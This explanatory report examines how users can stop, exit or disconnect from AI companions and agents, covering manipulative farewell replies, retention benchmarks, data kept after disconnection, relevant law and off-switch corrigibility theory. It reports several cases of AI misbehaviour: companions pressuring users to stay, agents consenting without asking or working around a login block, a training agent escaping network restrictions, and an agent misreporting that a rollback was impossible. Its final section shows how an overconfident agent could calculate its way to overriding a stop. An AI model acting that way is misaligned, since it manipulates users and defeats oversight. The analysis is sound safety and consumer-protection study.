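The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. The paper's abstract attributes this figure to "1,200 real farewells", but the researchers scripted the farewells, and the figure excludes Flourish's 200. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the companion pleaded that it needed the user or described physically holding the user back.

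The test doesn't show that the companies planned these replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and Character.ai's users create characters themselves. Some people may like a possessive character. But Flourish, a wellness app that sold no extras, shows that a companion can let people leave without pressuring them to stay.

To find out whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then send a goodbye. Jessie gave either a neutral reply or a manipulative one modelled on the apps. Participants could then end the conversation or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app:

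| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed (seconds) | Further messages sent | Wish to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something left to tell | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Even the most effective reply kept people for only about 80 extra seconds, but an app can use it every evening. The hint kept people there by making them curious, not because they were enjoying themselves. The other replies made people angry, and angry people wrote more, but their anger didn't make them stay longer. In about three quarters of 250 conversations where the user answered a manipulative reply, the user said again that they were leaving. Many were polite about it, including one who had been "grabbed"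 and offered to come back after eight.

In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it evidently works without a deep attachment.

The last column of the table matters most for companies. Begging and grabbing made people want to quit, which gives companies a commercial reason to remove those tactics. But the hint, which kept people longest, did not increase the wish to quit, even though readers recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. Competition would probably remove the crude tactics and leave the most effective one. However, the participants were imagining an app they didn't use, and nobody tracked whether real customers left.

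### How general chatbots hold on

General chatbots are less likely to plead, but they can still encourage attachment. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts, written with help from AI models, to provoke six kinds of manipulative behaviour. One is "user retention", which means trying to create a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is. AI judges found this behaviour in 77% of replies on average across 14 models, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

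A 2026 retest, *DarkBench+* by Liu, Jing and colleagues, covered nearly 40 mostly newer models and found user retention in 72.4% of replies in Chinese and 75.2% in English. User retention had been among the most common problems in the earlier test, and this time it was the most common. Even the best models showed it in about four out of ten replies.

The similar averages make the result look more reliable than it is. Llama 3 70B was in both studies, and its score fell from 97% to 65% in English although the model hadn't changed, so the score must depend heavily on the prompts and the judges. Both studies also used prompts designed to provoke the behaviour, so the averages don't mean that chatbots do this in three quarters of ordinary conversations. Neither benchmark measures what a chatbot does when the user says goodbye.

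*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on opening messages that people had sent to ChatGPT, along with rewritten versions. The checks included one for "engagement hooks", defined as any tactic that prolongs the conversation, encourages return visits or fosters dependency beyond what the user asked for. The lowest violation rate of any model fell from 27% in April 2026 to 14% in September. That rate combines nine requirements, including ones on flattery and artificially human speech, so it doesn't show how common hooks are. The fall does suggest that companies can change this sort of behaviour quickly.

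A chatbot can also keep people talking without any trick at the end of the conversation. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) points to the limitless choice of topics, so there is always more to talk about. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied the chat logs of people who had developed delusions while using chatbots. It found that conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot. This is only a correlation, and people who are already attached may both write such messages and stay longer.

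Marta's email agent is unlikely to beg her to stay, but it could easily use a curiosity hook by ending its report with "Before you go, I noticed something odd in your invoices."

### Leaving in the middle of a task

Suppose Marta asks an agent to buy her a desk chair. It takes over her browser, compares fifteen chairs, puts one in the basket and starts the checkout. Then it suggests a footrest. Marta decides to finish the purchase herself.

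A user who wants to leave may first press the back button. Some websites insert pages into the browser's history, so that pressing "back" leads to an advert or a page the user never visited. Google's *Introducing a new spam policy for "back button hijacking"* (2026), announced on 13 April, made this an explicit violation of its rules for websites. Since 15 June, Google has been able to push offending sites down its search results or take manual action against them. Site owners are responsible even if the code came from an advertising platform they use.

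The penalty only matters to sites that depend on Google for visitors, so it gives an agent's maker little reason to worry about the agent's own app. An agent can also interfere with the back button without being designed to deceive. If it has opened fifteen product pages in Marta's browser, she may have to go back through all of them to reach what she was reading before. A button that returns her directly to that page would solve the problem. If the agent uses a browser on the provider's servers, her own back button has no effect on it.

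Going back doesn't cancel an order the agent has already placed, so the interface should keep "leave this page" separate from "cancel this order" and show whether the user can still cancel.

#### Finishing by hand

Marta needs the basket as well as the controls to finish the purchase herself. If the basket exists only in the agent's remote browser, she will have to search for the chair again after leaving. She will probably let the agent finish instead, for the same reason she hesitated to stop it fifty minutes into planning her trip. The agent should either hand over the open checkout page or give her a link to the chair, the delivery details it has entered, and a note of anything it has already agreed to.

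That note matters because agents can agree to things on the user's behalf. Tang and colleagues asked an agent running on GPT-4o to subscribe to a content creator. A misleading question on the page led it to treat consent to personalised advertising as a required step, and it consented without asking the user.

The agent also needs to be able to walk away from the website. People often abandon a site that frustrates them, and Tang and colleagues count this as successfully avoiding manipulation. To make the comparison fair, they told the agents built on general-purpose models that they could give up too. The agents they tested still tended to prioritize finishing the task, sometimes even after noticing the manipulation. A user who says "buy this chair" probably doesn't mean "at any price and on any terms", so an agent should treat not buying it as an acceptable result, as long as it explains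 why.

#### Taking no for an answer

After suggesting the footrest, the agent may suggest a lamp, then remind the user to reorder printer paper, then offer to watch for price drops. Each suggestion takes only a second to refuse, but together they turn one errand into an open-ended session. Kran and colleagues warn that nagging could also appear in apps that send phone notifications, where it can reach people after they leave.

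An agent should treat a refusal as lasting for the rest of the conversation, even if the topic changes. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) uses this rule in its scoring instructions for a much more serious case, how chatbots respond when a person with suicidal thoughts doesn't want to contact anyone else. If Marta turns down a weekly inbox clean-up, the agent shouldn't offer it again in different words ten minutes later. If the agent has a memory, the refusal should also carry over to the next session. A real change in circumstances, such as a mailbox about to run out of space, can justify asking once more.

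#### What keeps running

According to Sacra's *ChatGPT Narrows Instinct's Edge*, OpenAI's ChatGPT Work can keep running after the user leaves the session. It can also run scheduled tasks, once or repeatedly, or monitor something for changes, so it may still be active when the user believes they have left.

The user needs to know what will continue, for how long, and where to stop it. For Marta's email agent, the list might look like this:

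| Work | After she closes the window | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Archiving newsletters | Continues for about four minutes | Stop button, also in the phone app |
| Twelve replies | Stay as drafts | Nothing to stop |
| Junk clean-up | Runs every Monday at nine | Delete the schedule |

This list should be on the screen from the start of the run and remain available from another device. Showing it in a pop-up as she leaves would put another obstacle in her way, and the pop-up wouldn't appear if her laptop ran out of power. Scheduled jobs also need an end date or an occasional reminder that they exist, since someone who set one up in March may have forgotten it by June.

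### Leaving the service

Instinct is a personal assistant that connects to people's accounts and carries out tasks for them. In August 2026 it was still in private testing when Claire Vo, who founded an AI product company, disconnected it from her Google account. Three hours later it sent her a summary of her emails.

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* explains that Instinct wrote the summary from copies of Vo's emails, which it had kept so that it could search them later. The last stored email dated from before the disconnection. This fits Vo's account that the Google connection was off, and there is no confirmation that Instinct could still read her mailbox after the disconnection.

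The connection may therefore have closed as its designers intended, but the result was not what a reasonable user would expect. "Disconnect" stopped new emails from coming in, but it didn't delete the old ones or stop the agent from using them, which users see as part of the same decision.

Instinct replied publicly only in very general terms, telling the *Wall Street Journal* that it was taking the security concerns seriously, according to Captain Compliance, a privacy firm. In the same statement, it confirmed that it was raising $250 million. Testers had also objected to its terms of service, which gave the company a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence that covered storing and reproducing material. Users therefore can't rely on the contract to end the company's access to what it already holds, though the clause doesn't prove that the company keeps everything forever.

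Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), which the company revised five days after the incident, says that anyone who disagrees with a change should stop using the service. As Vo's case shows, stopping does not delete the copies. Deletion may also come too late if the company has already used the data to train a model. Norton's *Is Instinct safe to use?* (2026) warned that Instinct's default settings allowed data sharing, including for training, and that users can't withdraw data once it is in a training set. Norton sells security software, so it benefits from such worries, but removing one person's emails from a trained model is very difficult.

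#### Withdrawing permission properly

Marta can avoid part of this problem by withdrawing access in her mail account as well as in the agent's app. The mail provider then refuses any further requests, whatever the agent's own software does. An enforced stop has the same advantage over typing "stop" into the chat. But the mail provider can't delete copies of her data on somebody else's servers, so she also has to ask the agent's provider to delete them.

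A complete disconnection would do four things:

- block new access to the account
- cancel running and scheduled work that depends on it
- delete stored copies, or give a date by which they will be gone
- list anything that the provider will keep, with the reason

There can be good reasons to keep some data after a user disconnects. A user who disconnects by mistake would benefit from a few days to reverse it, and a company may need records of payments. Immediate deletion also conflicts with undo, because the agent can't restore an email if it has no record of moving it. The user should be able to choose between pausing the connection, which keeps the copies, and removing it, which deletes them.

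Larger companies keep data after a user leaves too. In *Google Left AI Surveillance Switched On in Your Gmail*, the lawyer Jackson (2026) writes that Google holds every Gemini chat for 72 hours even when the user has turned off activity storage. If a human reviewer has taken a copy of a chat, Google can keep that copy, unlinked from the account, for up to three years after the user deletes the original. Jackson also found that switching off Gmail's AI features takes several settings, and that some changes made on a computer don't carry over to the phone. A user who changes only one setting may well think they have turned the features off.

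Closing the account can be harder still. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research on services that accept deletion requests only from a desktop browser, or that make users confirm by email. A confirmation email is a sensible protection against someone else deleting the account, but refusing requests from a phone doesn't protect anyone, particularly if the user signed up on one.

#### Taking the memory along

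Users can easily take much of the agent's work with them when they switch to another agent. Marta's emails and calendar are in her own accounts, and a programmer's code is usually in a Git repository that any other agent can open. The agent's memory is harder to take. Over a year it may have learned that Marta never flies before nine, that one client prefers German and that invoices from a certain supplier look like junk but aren't. A rival agent would start without this and repeat mistakes she corrected long ago.

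This makes leaving harder even if the provider never manipulates anyone, and it gives providers a reason not to make moving too easy. Sacra, which analyses companies for investors, argues that assistants increasingly need to own a daily routine in which memory leads directly to purchases and bookings. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2026) lists "data and memory exploitation" first among the five areas of concern in its survey of 37 manipulative chatbot designs. The Center criticises default settings that maximise the data chatbots collect and keep, with little transparency.

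Marta can move the memory most simply by asking the old agent to write out everything it remembers about her and pasting the list into the new one. This needs no special feature and takes a few minutes, but the model is writing a summary and may leave things out or invent them. An export that ordinary software produces directly from the stored notes is more reliable. Ideally, it would include each note's date and origin, so she could see which notes are out of date.

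She should read the list before importing it, because the notes may contain details about her clients that she shouldn't share with another company. A note such as "simple replies can go out without asking" is a permission she gave to one agent after watching it work. She hasn't yet seen how the new agent works, so an import should bring in facts and preferences but leave permissions and schedules switched off until she turns them on again.

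Some of what keeps people with an agent can't be exported. When Replika removed erotic role-play from its companions, users reported something like grief, according to De Freitas and colleagues. A list of shared memories wouldn't give such a user the same companion on another service, so companion apps have good reason to be especially careful about how they treat people who want to leave.

### When holding on might help the user

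A message to a user who is about to leave can be useful. If Marta is about to close the window and her unpaid hotel booking expires in ten minutes, she would want to know. *Pingquanqi (Equalizer)* (2026) reports that in *Siren Song*, a study with 34 participants, users came to see even dark patterns as normal and "helpful". They may have been right about some of them. But people are not always good judges of which messages help them, since the participants who stayed to hear what Jessie had to say didn't enjoy the conversation any more than those who got a neutral reply.

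A designer can tell a useful reminder from a hook by checking whether the message gives its information at once. "Your hotel booking expires at 6:10 unless you pay" does, whereas a hook withholds the information so that the user has to stay to find out. An agent's last message should therefore be complete and require no answer. If a question can wait, the agent can leave it in the list of pending work for when the user returns.

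#### Binding oneself in advance

Some people want an agent to refuse some of their requests. Suppose Marta buys things late at night and regrets them in the morning, so she tells her shopping agent to refuse any order she places after eleven. At midnight she asks it to lift the ban. If the agent always agrees immediately, the ban is useless, but if it never agrees, she has lost control of the agent.

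A delay that she chose in advance is a reasonable compromise. She can cancel the ban at any time, but the cancellation takes effect the next morning. The delay restricts what the agent does for her, but she can still close the agent and buy the lamp herself. She can also still stop anything the agent is doing, because a promise not to start new orders is no reason to continue an existing one.

A request to be kept in the conversation needs more caution. A student might ask a study assistant to talk them out of quitting before nine o'clock. The assistant can fairly remind them once of that request, but should then let them go. Huang and colleagues allow for such cases by treating their rules as defaults that an informed adult may override. The override has to come from an actual request. A company can't infer it from somebody's using the app for four hours a day, which may be a habit that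 person wishes they could change. In their wider design code, Huang and colleagues also say that products should support users' own time limits, and this seems the more common need.

#### When a goodbye may be a warning

The strongest case for not simply letting someone leave is when their goodbye suggests suicide. The chatbot should ask directly whether they are in danger and tell them how to reach immediate help, even if this delays their departure.

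This exception doesn't justify keeping the person talking for its own sake. *EUDAIMONIA* checks whether a chatbot presents itself as a source of comfort or a replacement for human contact when a user is distressed. Such a reply can sound caring and still make the user less likely to call a friend. The 26 models failed this check 63% of the time, on messages that the researchers had selected because they tend to provoke this behavior.

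*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* usefully gives separate scores for whether the chatbot encourages the user to seek outside help, whether it offers to continue talking, and whether it presents itself as the user's support. Almost every model offers to continue, and under the scoring instructions, that offer alone doesn't count as approval of relying only on the chatbot. An open conversation may be much better than none for someone who has nobody else to talk to at three in the morning.

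If a chatbot repeats the same hotline number in every message after a person has refused help, it may drive them away, but if it never mentions the number again, it could leave them without help when things get worse. The chatbot should stop repeating the number routinely after a refusal, but a new sign of danger, such as a mention of a method or a time, is a good reason to ask again. It can also ask what makes contacting someone difficult, since the obstacle may be practical. For example, a person who doesn't want to speak aloud in a shared flat could use a text line.

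## What does the law require?

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a law that gives every user of an AI agent the right to stop it, undo what it did and leave. Several rules cover part of this, but lawmakers wrote most of them with websites, subscriptions or high-risk AI systems in mind. The main ones stood as follows in December 2026:

| Exit | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Adopted, but doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest |
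| Undoing a mistaken order | Section 10 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | In force in 49 states |
| Undoing an agent's unexpected action | UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting | Adopted in 2024 as a model, not binding by itself |
| Undoing an online purchase | EU withdrawal function | Applies since 19 June 2026 |
| Withdrawing consent and moving data | EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Applies since May 2018 |
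| Cancelling a subscription | US federal law of 2010 and California's renewal law | In force, with stricter Californian rules since July 2025 |
| Controlling a shopping agent | EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed on 11 November 2026 |

### A stop button for high-risk systems

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act contains the clearest legal requirement for a stop button. The people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. A button that left a customer database half converted would probably not meet this requirement. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and must stay aware that people tend to rely on such output too much.

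The system's provider has to make this possible, and the operator, which the Act calls the deployer, has to choose competent people to oversee the system. Those people therefore control the stop button. They may or may not include the user who gave the agent its task, and a job applicant whom the system rejects has no access to the button.

The Act has no separate category for agents, so whether a system is high-risk depends on its use. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses, along with AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery. Marta's email agent isn't high-risk when it archives newsletters, but it probably would be if her firm used it to filter job applications. The line isn't always obvious, and the European Commission published draft guidelines on it in July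 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

The requirement would probably not cover the agents that deleted Summer Yue's emails, the databases at SaaStr and PocketOS, and Tassos's drive. Whether it covers a system depends on the kind of decision the system influences, such as who gets a job or a loan, and not on how much damage the system can do to its user's files.

High-risk systems in the listed fields were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before that date, amended the Act to postpone this. *Article 113* now sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the listed fields and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 14* still requires these systems to be designed for human oversight, but no provider has to comply yet. Systems already on the market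 when the duty starts generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly.

### Shutting down a whole system

Recent American proposals for an AI "kill switch" concern slowing or shutting down an entire AI system, for all its users, if it became dangerous. This differs from Marta's stop button, which ends one run.

*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes three proposals for an AI kill switch. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the switch with the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on 18 September telling state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable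 models and to check regularly that it works.

None of these would help a user whose agent is deleting the wrong files. A shutdown could even hurt her by ending her run halfway through a payment. But a shutdown and a user's own stop can fail in similar ways. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off after about 12 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later, but the training run didn't stop automatically, although OpenAI had expected it to. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Newsom's demand for regular checks is therefore at least as important as the switch.

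### Getting out of a mistaken order

The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for states to adopt, completed the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act in 1999. Every US state except New York has adopted the Act, which includes a rule on mistakes with "electronic agents". An electronic agent under the Act is a program that someone uses to take or respond to actions without a person reviewing each one, so the term covers an ordinary web checkout as well as an AI sales agent.

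Suppose Marta lives in Ohio and wants a $240 desk chair for her home. She orders it from a shop's AI sales agent, types "11" instead of "1", and the agent charges her $2,640 at once. Section 10 lets her avoid the effect of the order if she meets all of these conditions:

| Condition | Marta's order |
|---|---|
| An individual made the error while dealing with another party's electronic agent | She typed the wrong number to the shop's agent |
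| The agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error | It showed no total beforehand and offered no way to change the order |
| On learning of the error, the individual promptly reports it and says she didn't intend to be bound | She writes to the shop as soon as she sees the receipt |
| She takes reasonable steps to return what she received, following reasonable instructions | She sends back all eleven chairs as the shop tells her to |
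| She hasn't used the goods or gained anything from them | The chairs are still in their boxes |

If she had unpacked one and worked in it for a week, she would probably lose the protection. The shop can't remove this protection in its terms of sale.

But the shop can easily avoid the rule by adding a review page, and the official commentary on the Act recommends a confirmation screen for this purpose. If the screen had shown "11 chairs, $2,640", Marta would have had her opportunity to correct the number, even if she clicked "confirm" out of habit, as people tend to. She would then have had to rely on the shop's returns policy or the general law of mistake.

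The rule also fits badly when Marta uses an agent of her own. If she correctly asks for one chair and her agent orders eleven, her software, rather than Marta herself, has made the error in dealing with the shop's system. The Act also allows two electronic agents to make a binding contract without any person reviewing it. So Marta, who never saw the order, has a weaker claim under Section 10 than someone who mistyped an order.

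Other recent law also treats an agent's acts as its user's. In August 2026 a US appeals court lifted a preliminary order that Amazon had won against Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the law firm William Fry, the court held on the evidence before it that, under the federal law against computer intrusion, the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems. The ruling helps users send agents where they like, but it also suggests that users may be held responsible for what the agents do there.

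The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) deals with this more directly in its 2024 model law. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party can't rely on the action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this. A shop that received an order for 11,000 chairs to a private flat should suspect a fault, but Marta's argument is much weaker if the order was for eleven. The model law has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it.

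### Fourteen days to change one's mind

EU consumers can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days "for any reason without justification to the seller", according to the *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) from BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations.

Since 19 June 2026, under Directive (EU) 2023/2673, a trader that sells through a website or app must provide a withdrawal function there. It must be labelled "withdraw from contract here" or similar, be easy to find, and stay available throughout the withdrawal period. To withdraw, the consumer gives or confirms a name, identifies the contract, and presses a second button to confirm. The trader must then promptly send an acknowledgement showing what the consumer submitted and when.

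If Marta lived in Germany and her agent bought the chair for her home, she could return it even if she hadn't seen the checkout page. The WCAG rule on submissions doesn't guarantee that right. She may have to pay for the return, though, and the shop may deduct money for lost value if she has used the chair more than she needed to inspect it.

This right doesn't cover several purchases that agents commonly make, including flights, hotel rooms booked for specific dates and goods made to order. It also protects only consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. Marta's business trip is excluded on both grounds, so whether she can cancel for free depends on what her agent books.

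### Withdrawing consent and cancelling

The GDPR gives people in the EU the right to withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. A company that lets users connect a mailbox with one tap therefore shouldn't make them email customer support to withdraw consent. But withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, and it doesn't affect data that the company holds on another legal basis, such as performing a contract. Claire Vo's assistant still had copies of her emails after it was disconnected, so someone in her position would be wise to request erasure too.

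The right to move data to another agent covers only data that the person provided, and only when the company processes it automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. The company must supply the data in a common machine-readable format. European data protection authorities count records of a person's activity as "provided", but not conclusions that the company draws from them. Marta can therefore take a note that she never flies before nine if she told her agent so, but probably not if the agent worked it out from her bookings. She can still ask for a copy of the inferred note under the separate right of access.

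The US Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 requires online sellers to offer "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges. In October 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a more specific rule that would have required cancelling a subscription to be at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, days before its main provisions took effect, because the FTC had skipped a required analysis of costs and benefits. The FTC has since sought public comments on a new rule. It still enforces the 2010 law, and in September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the agency's claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult.

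California is stricter. Anyone who signed up online must be able to cancel online, without steps that obstruct or delay them. Under amendments covering contracts made, changed or extended since 1 July 2025, a business may show a discount to a customer who is cancelling only if a "click to cancel" button or its equivalent stays visible beside the offer. An agent's maker could easily comply by keeping the button on screen in the chat window while the agent makes its offer. A chatbot that made customers argue with it before it cancelled anything would probably break the rule.

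### The EU's proposal for shopping agents

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. It is only a proposal, and EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that Parliament and Council have yet to take positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the final law entered into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases.

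Article 26 covers software that makes contracts for consumers. When people first use such an agent, they would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only some, or none. *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* gives a maximum price as an example of a criterion for the second option. Users could change their choice at any time, and the agent would have to show the price and the seller's identity whenever it asked for confirmation. Using an agent would not waive any consumer rights, even if the user had chosen to confirm nothing. Financial services are excluded.

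The middle setting seems the most useful, because people can set it once and then read only a few prompts. But they have to choose before they see the agent work, so the right to change the setting later matters a lot.

The choice would not apply if the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has another conflict of interest. The agent would then have to disclose the conflict and ask for confirmation every time. Legal 500 points out that an agent funded by subscriptions could buy on its own, while one funded by commissions would have to keep stopping to ask. The rule gives providers a good reason to avoid commissions. If commissions stayed common, it would protect users less well, because they would soon click through the disclosures without reading them.

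The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act would also ban interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". A companion app that pressures someone to stay after they say goodbye could therefore break consumer law even if it sells them nothing in that conversation. The proposal would also give consumers a way to turn off addictive features, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Digital Fairness Act*.

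Under the draft, a free trial would turn into a paid contract only if the consumer expressly confirmed it at the end. In *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), four experts comment on the draft. Busch, a law professor, welcomes the free-trial rule but warns that it leaves out trials that cost a token amount, such as one euro. A company could therefore avoid the rule by charging one euro for the trial.

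Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. The criticism is fair for off switches and settings, which help only people who find them. It applies less to the ban on manipulative interfaces, which companies would have to obey regardless of what users do.

### Regulating the agent's interface

In December 2025, Feng and colleagues proposed that regulators write rules for the interfaces of agents in general, including those that buy nothing. Their argument is that a visible control needs working software behind it, so a law that requires the control also forces the company to build the rest. They cite unsubscribe buttons in marketing emails, accessibility rules and privacy consent screens as precedents. From the systems they analysed, they drew six features that a law could require:

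- a visible record of the agent's reasoning, plans and actions
- controls for interrupting the agent and taking over
- a "watch mode", in which the user supervises directly while the agent handles sensitive information
- rules that users can set, for example on when the agent must ask
- a memory that users can inspect and edit
- a display showing that the agent is working in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and whether the isolation still holds

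Many companies already offer some of these features because customers like them. Feng and colleagues still want the law to require them, so that a company can't drop one for convenience or because a test shows people use the product more without it. They would start with the features companies have least reason to build, such as the display of the sandbox's condition.

By that standard, controls that let users leave should come near the top of the list. Companies have less reason to offer a good memory export than a good stop button, because the export makes an agent easier to abandon while the stop button helps sell it. Their list includes editing the memory but not taking it to a competitor. Commercial incentives haven't been enough for stop buttons either, since some of the agents Staufer and colleagues examined had no documented way to stop them.

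The main weakness of the proposal is that a company can comply in form only. Many sites did this with privacy consent screens, one of the proposal's precedents, by asking for consent with designs that steered people towards "accept". Feng and colleagues recognise much of this problem, noting that a record of the agent's reasoning may not match how it reached its decision, that a user in watch mode may look away, and that a company can bury the memory settings in a menu. A company could just as easily build a stop button that only appears to work, even without meaning to. An inspector who pressed it while the agent was drafting text would see the drafting stop, but would miss a subagent that kept deleting files.

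A law could reduce this problem by specifying what must happen after the user presses the button. For example, it could bar the agent and its subagents from starting anything new more than two seconds later. Feng and colleagues recommend preparing government institutes and outside evaluators to check that each feature behaves as expected. Without such tests, the proposal would achieve little. The evaluators would need to press the button at awkward moments, such as during a payment or while several tools are running.

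According to Sibony and colleagues, Article 29 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the act's new digital rules. A shopping agent that offered all three confirmation settings but nagged users until they chose "confirm none" could break that ban. Proving the breach would require testing the agent over many purchases, because the settings page alone would show nothing wrong.

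## Should the model itself treat a stop as binding?

An inspector can test whether a stop button halts an agent's programs, but people also try to stop agents in other ways. Marta may type "stop" into the chat from her phone. Her firm may block one of the agent's tools but leave another available that does the same job. In both cases, nothing outside the AI model guarantees that the agent will stop, so the result depends on how the model behaves.

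When a login problem blocked the agent at PocketOS, it looked for another way in. An agent that does this could also work around a stop by replacing a cancelled tool call with a different one that has the same effect.

AI researchers call a system "corrigible" if it cooperates when people correct it or shut it down. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the idea in *Corrigibility* (2015). They pointed out that an agent pursuing almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't reach the goal once it is switched off. Other researchers have since asked whether an agent could have a reason to accept shutdown.

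### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed such a reason in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Their model has one robot and one human. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is *U*. It is supposed to serve the human, but it doesn't know *U* exactly. The robot moves first and has three choices:

| Robot's choice | What happens next | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
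| Act at once | The human has no chance to intervene | E[*U*] |
| Switch itself off | Nothing | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | The human allows it if *U* is positive and otherwise switches the robot off | E[max(*U*, 0)] |

E means the expected value, the average over everything the robot thinks possible. If the human judges perfectly, then

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

The proof is that max(*U*, 0) is always at least as large as both *U* and 0, so its average can't be smaller than the average of either. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might be good and might also be harmful, but the robot gains nothing by waiting if it is already certain which.

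Suppose Marta's agent is about to clear out a folder. It estimates a 0.8 chance that she wants this. If she does, the action is worth +10 to her. Otherwise it is worth −20, because the folder holds something she needs.

```
Act at once:              0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
Wait for a perfect judge: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0     = 8
```

The difference of 4 is the expected loss that Marta prevents by saying no when she should.

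But people make mistakes. If Marta gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, she sometimes blocks a useful action, which lowers the expected value of waiting by 8*e*, and sometimes allows a harmful one, which lowers it by another 4*e*. Waiting is then worth 8 − 12*e*. This falls below 4 when *e* is greater than one third, so an agent that only compared expected values would stop consulting her.

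*The Off-Switch Game* relies on the assumptions that the human is somewhat rational and that the robot is uncertain about what the human wants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might have, and proved that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a human who communicates before the robot acts. The robot uses the message to estimate the human's preferences with a machine-learning model, then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer. It never disables its off switch if the human is fully rational, but if the human makes mistakes, it keeps the switch only if it is uncertain. The folder example shows that even uncertainty may not be enough. A learning method that gives only a best guess, with no measure of uncertainty,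 could therefore produce a robot that disables its own switch.

### When the agent is too sure

The argument gets weaker as the agent becomes more confident. The table keeps the same gain of 10 and loss of 20 but changes the agent's estimate:

| Agent's estimate that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Human error rate above which waiting doesn't pay |
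|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

Now suppose Marta says "stop", and she is right nine times out of ten. If the agent was 80% sure that continuing was right, her message should lower its estimate to about 31%. Continuing would then have an expected value of −10.8, so the agent stops. If it was 99% sure, it is still about 92% sure after her message, and continuing has an expected value of +7.5, so an agent that followed this calculation would override her.

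That would be fine if the 99% were justified. But Jason Lemkin's agent was confidently wrong when it told him a rollback was impossible. The agent that most needs stopping is one with a badly mistaken estimate, and it would use that estimate to decide whether to obey.

Ryan Carey made this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). In that framework, a robot has a reason to obey a shutdown command only if the command gives it useful information about what people value. Carey constructed cases in which a programmer's mistake in representing human values removed that reason. He argued that obedience should depend on something much smaller, such as one verified part of the program, so that it doesn't require the robot's entire picture of human values to be correct.

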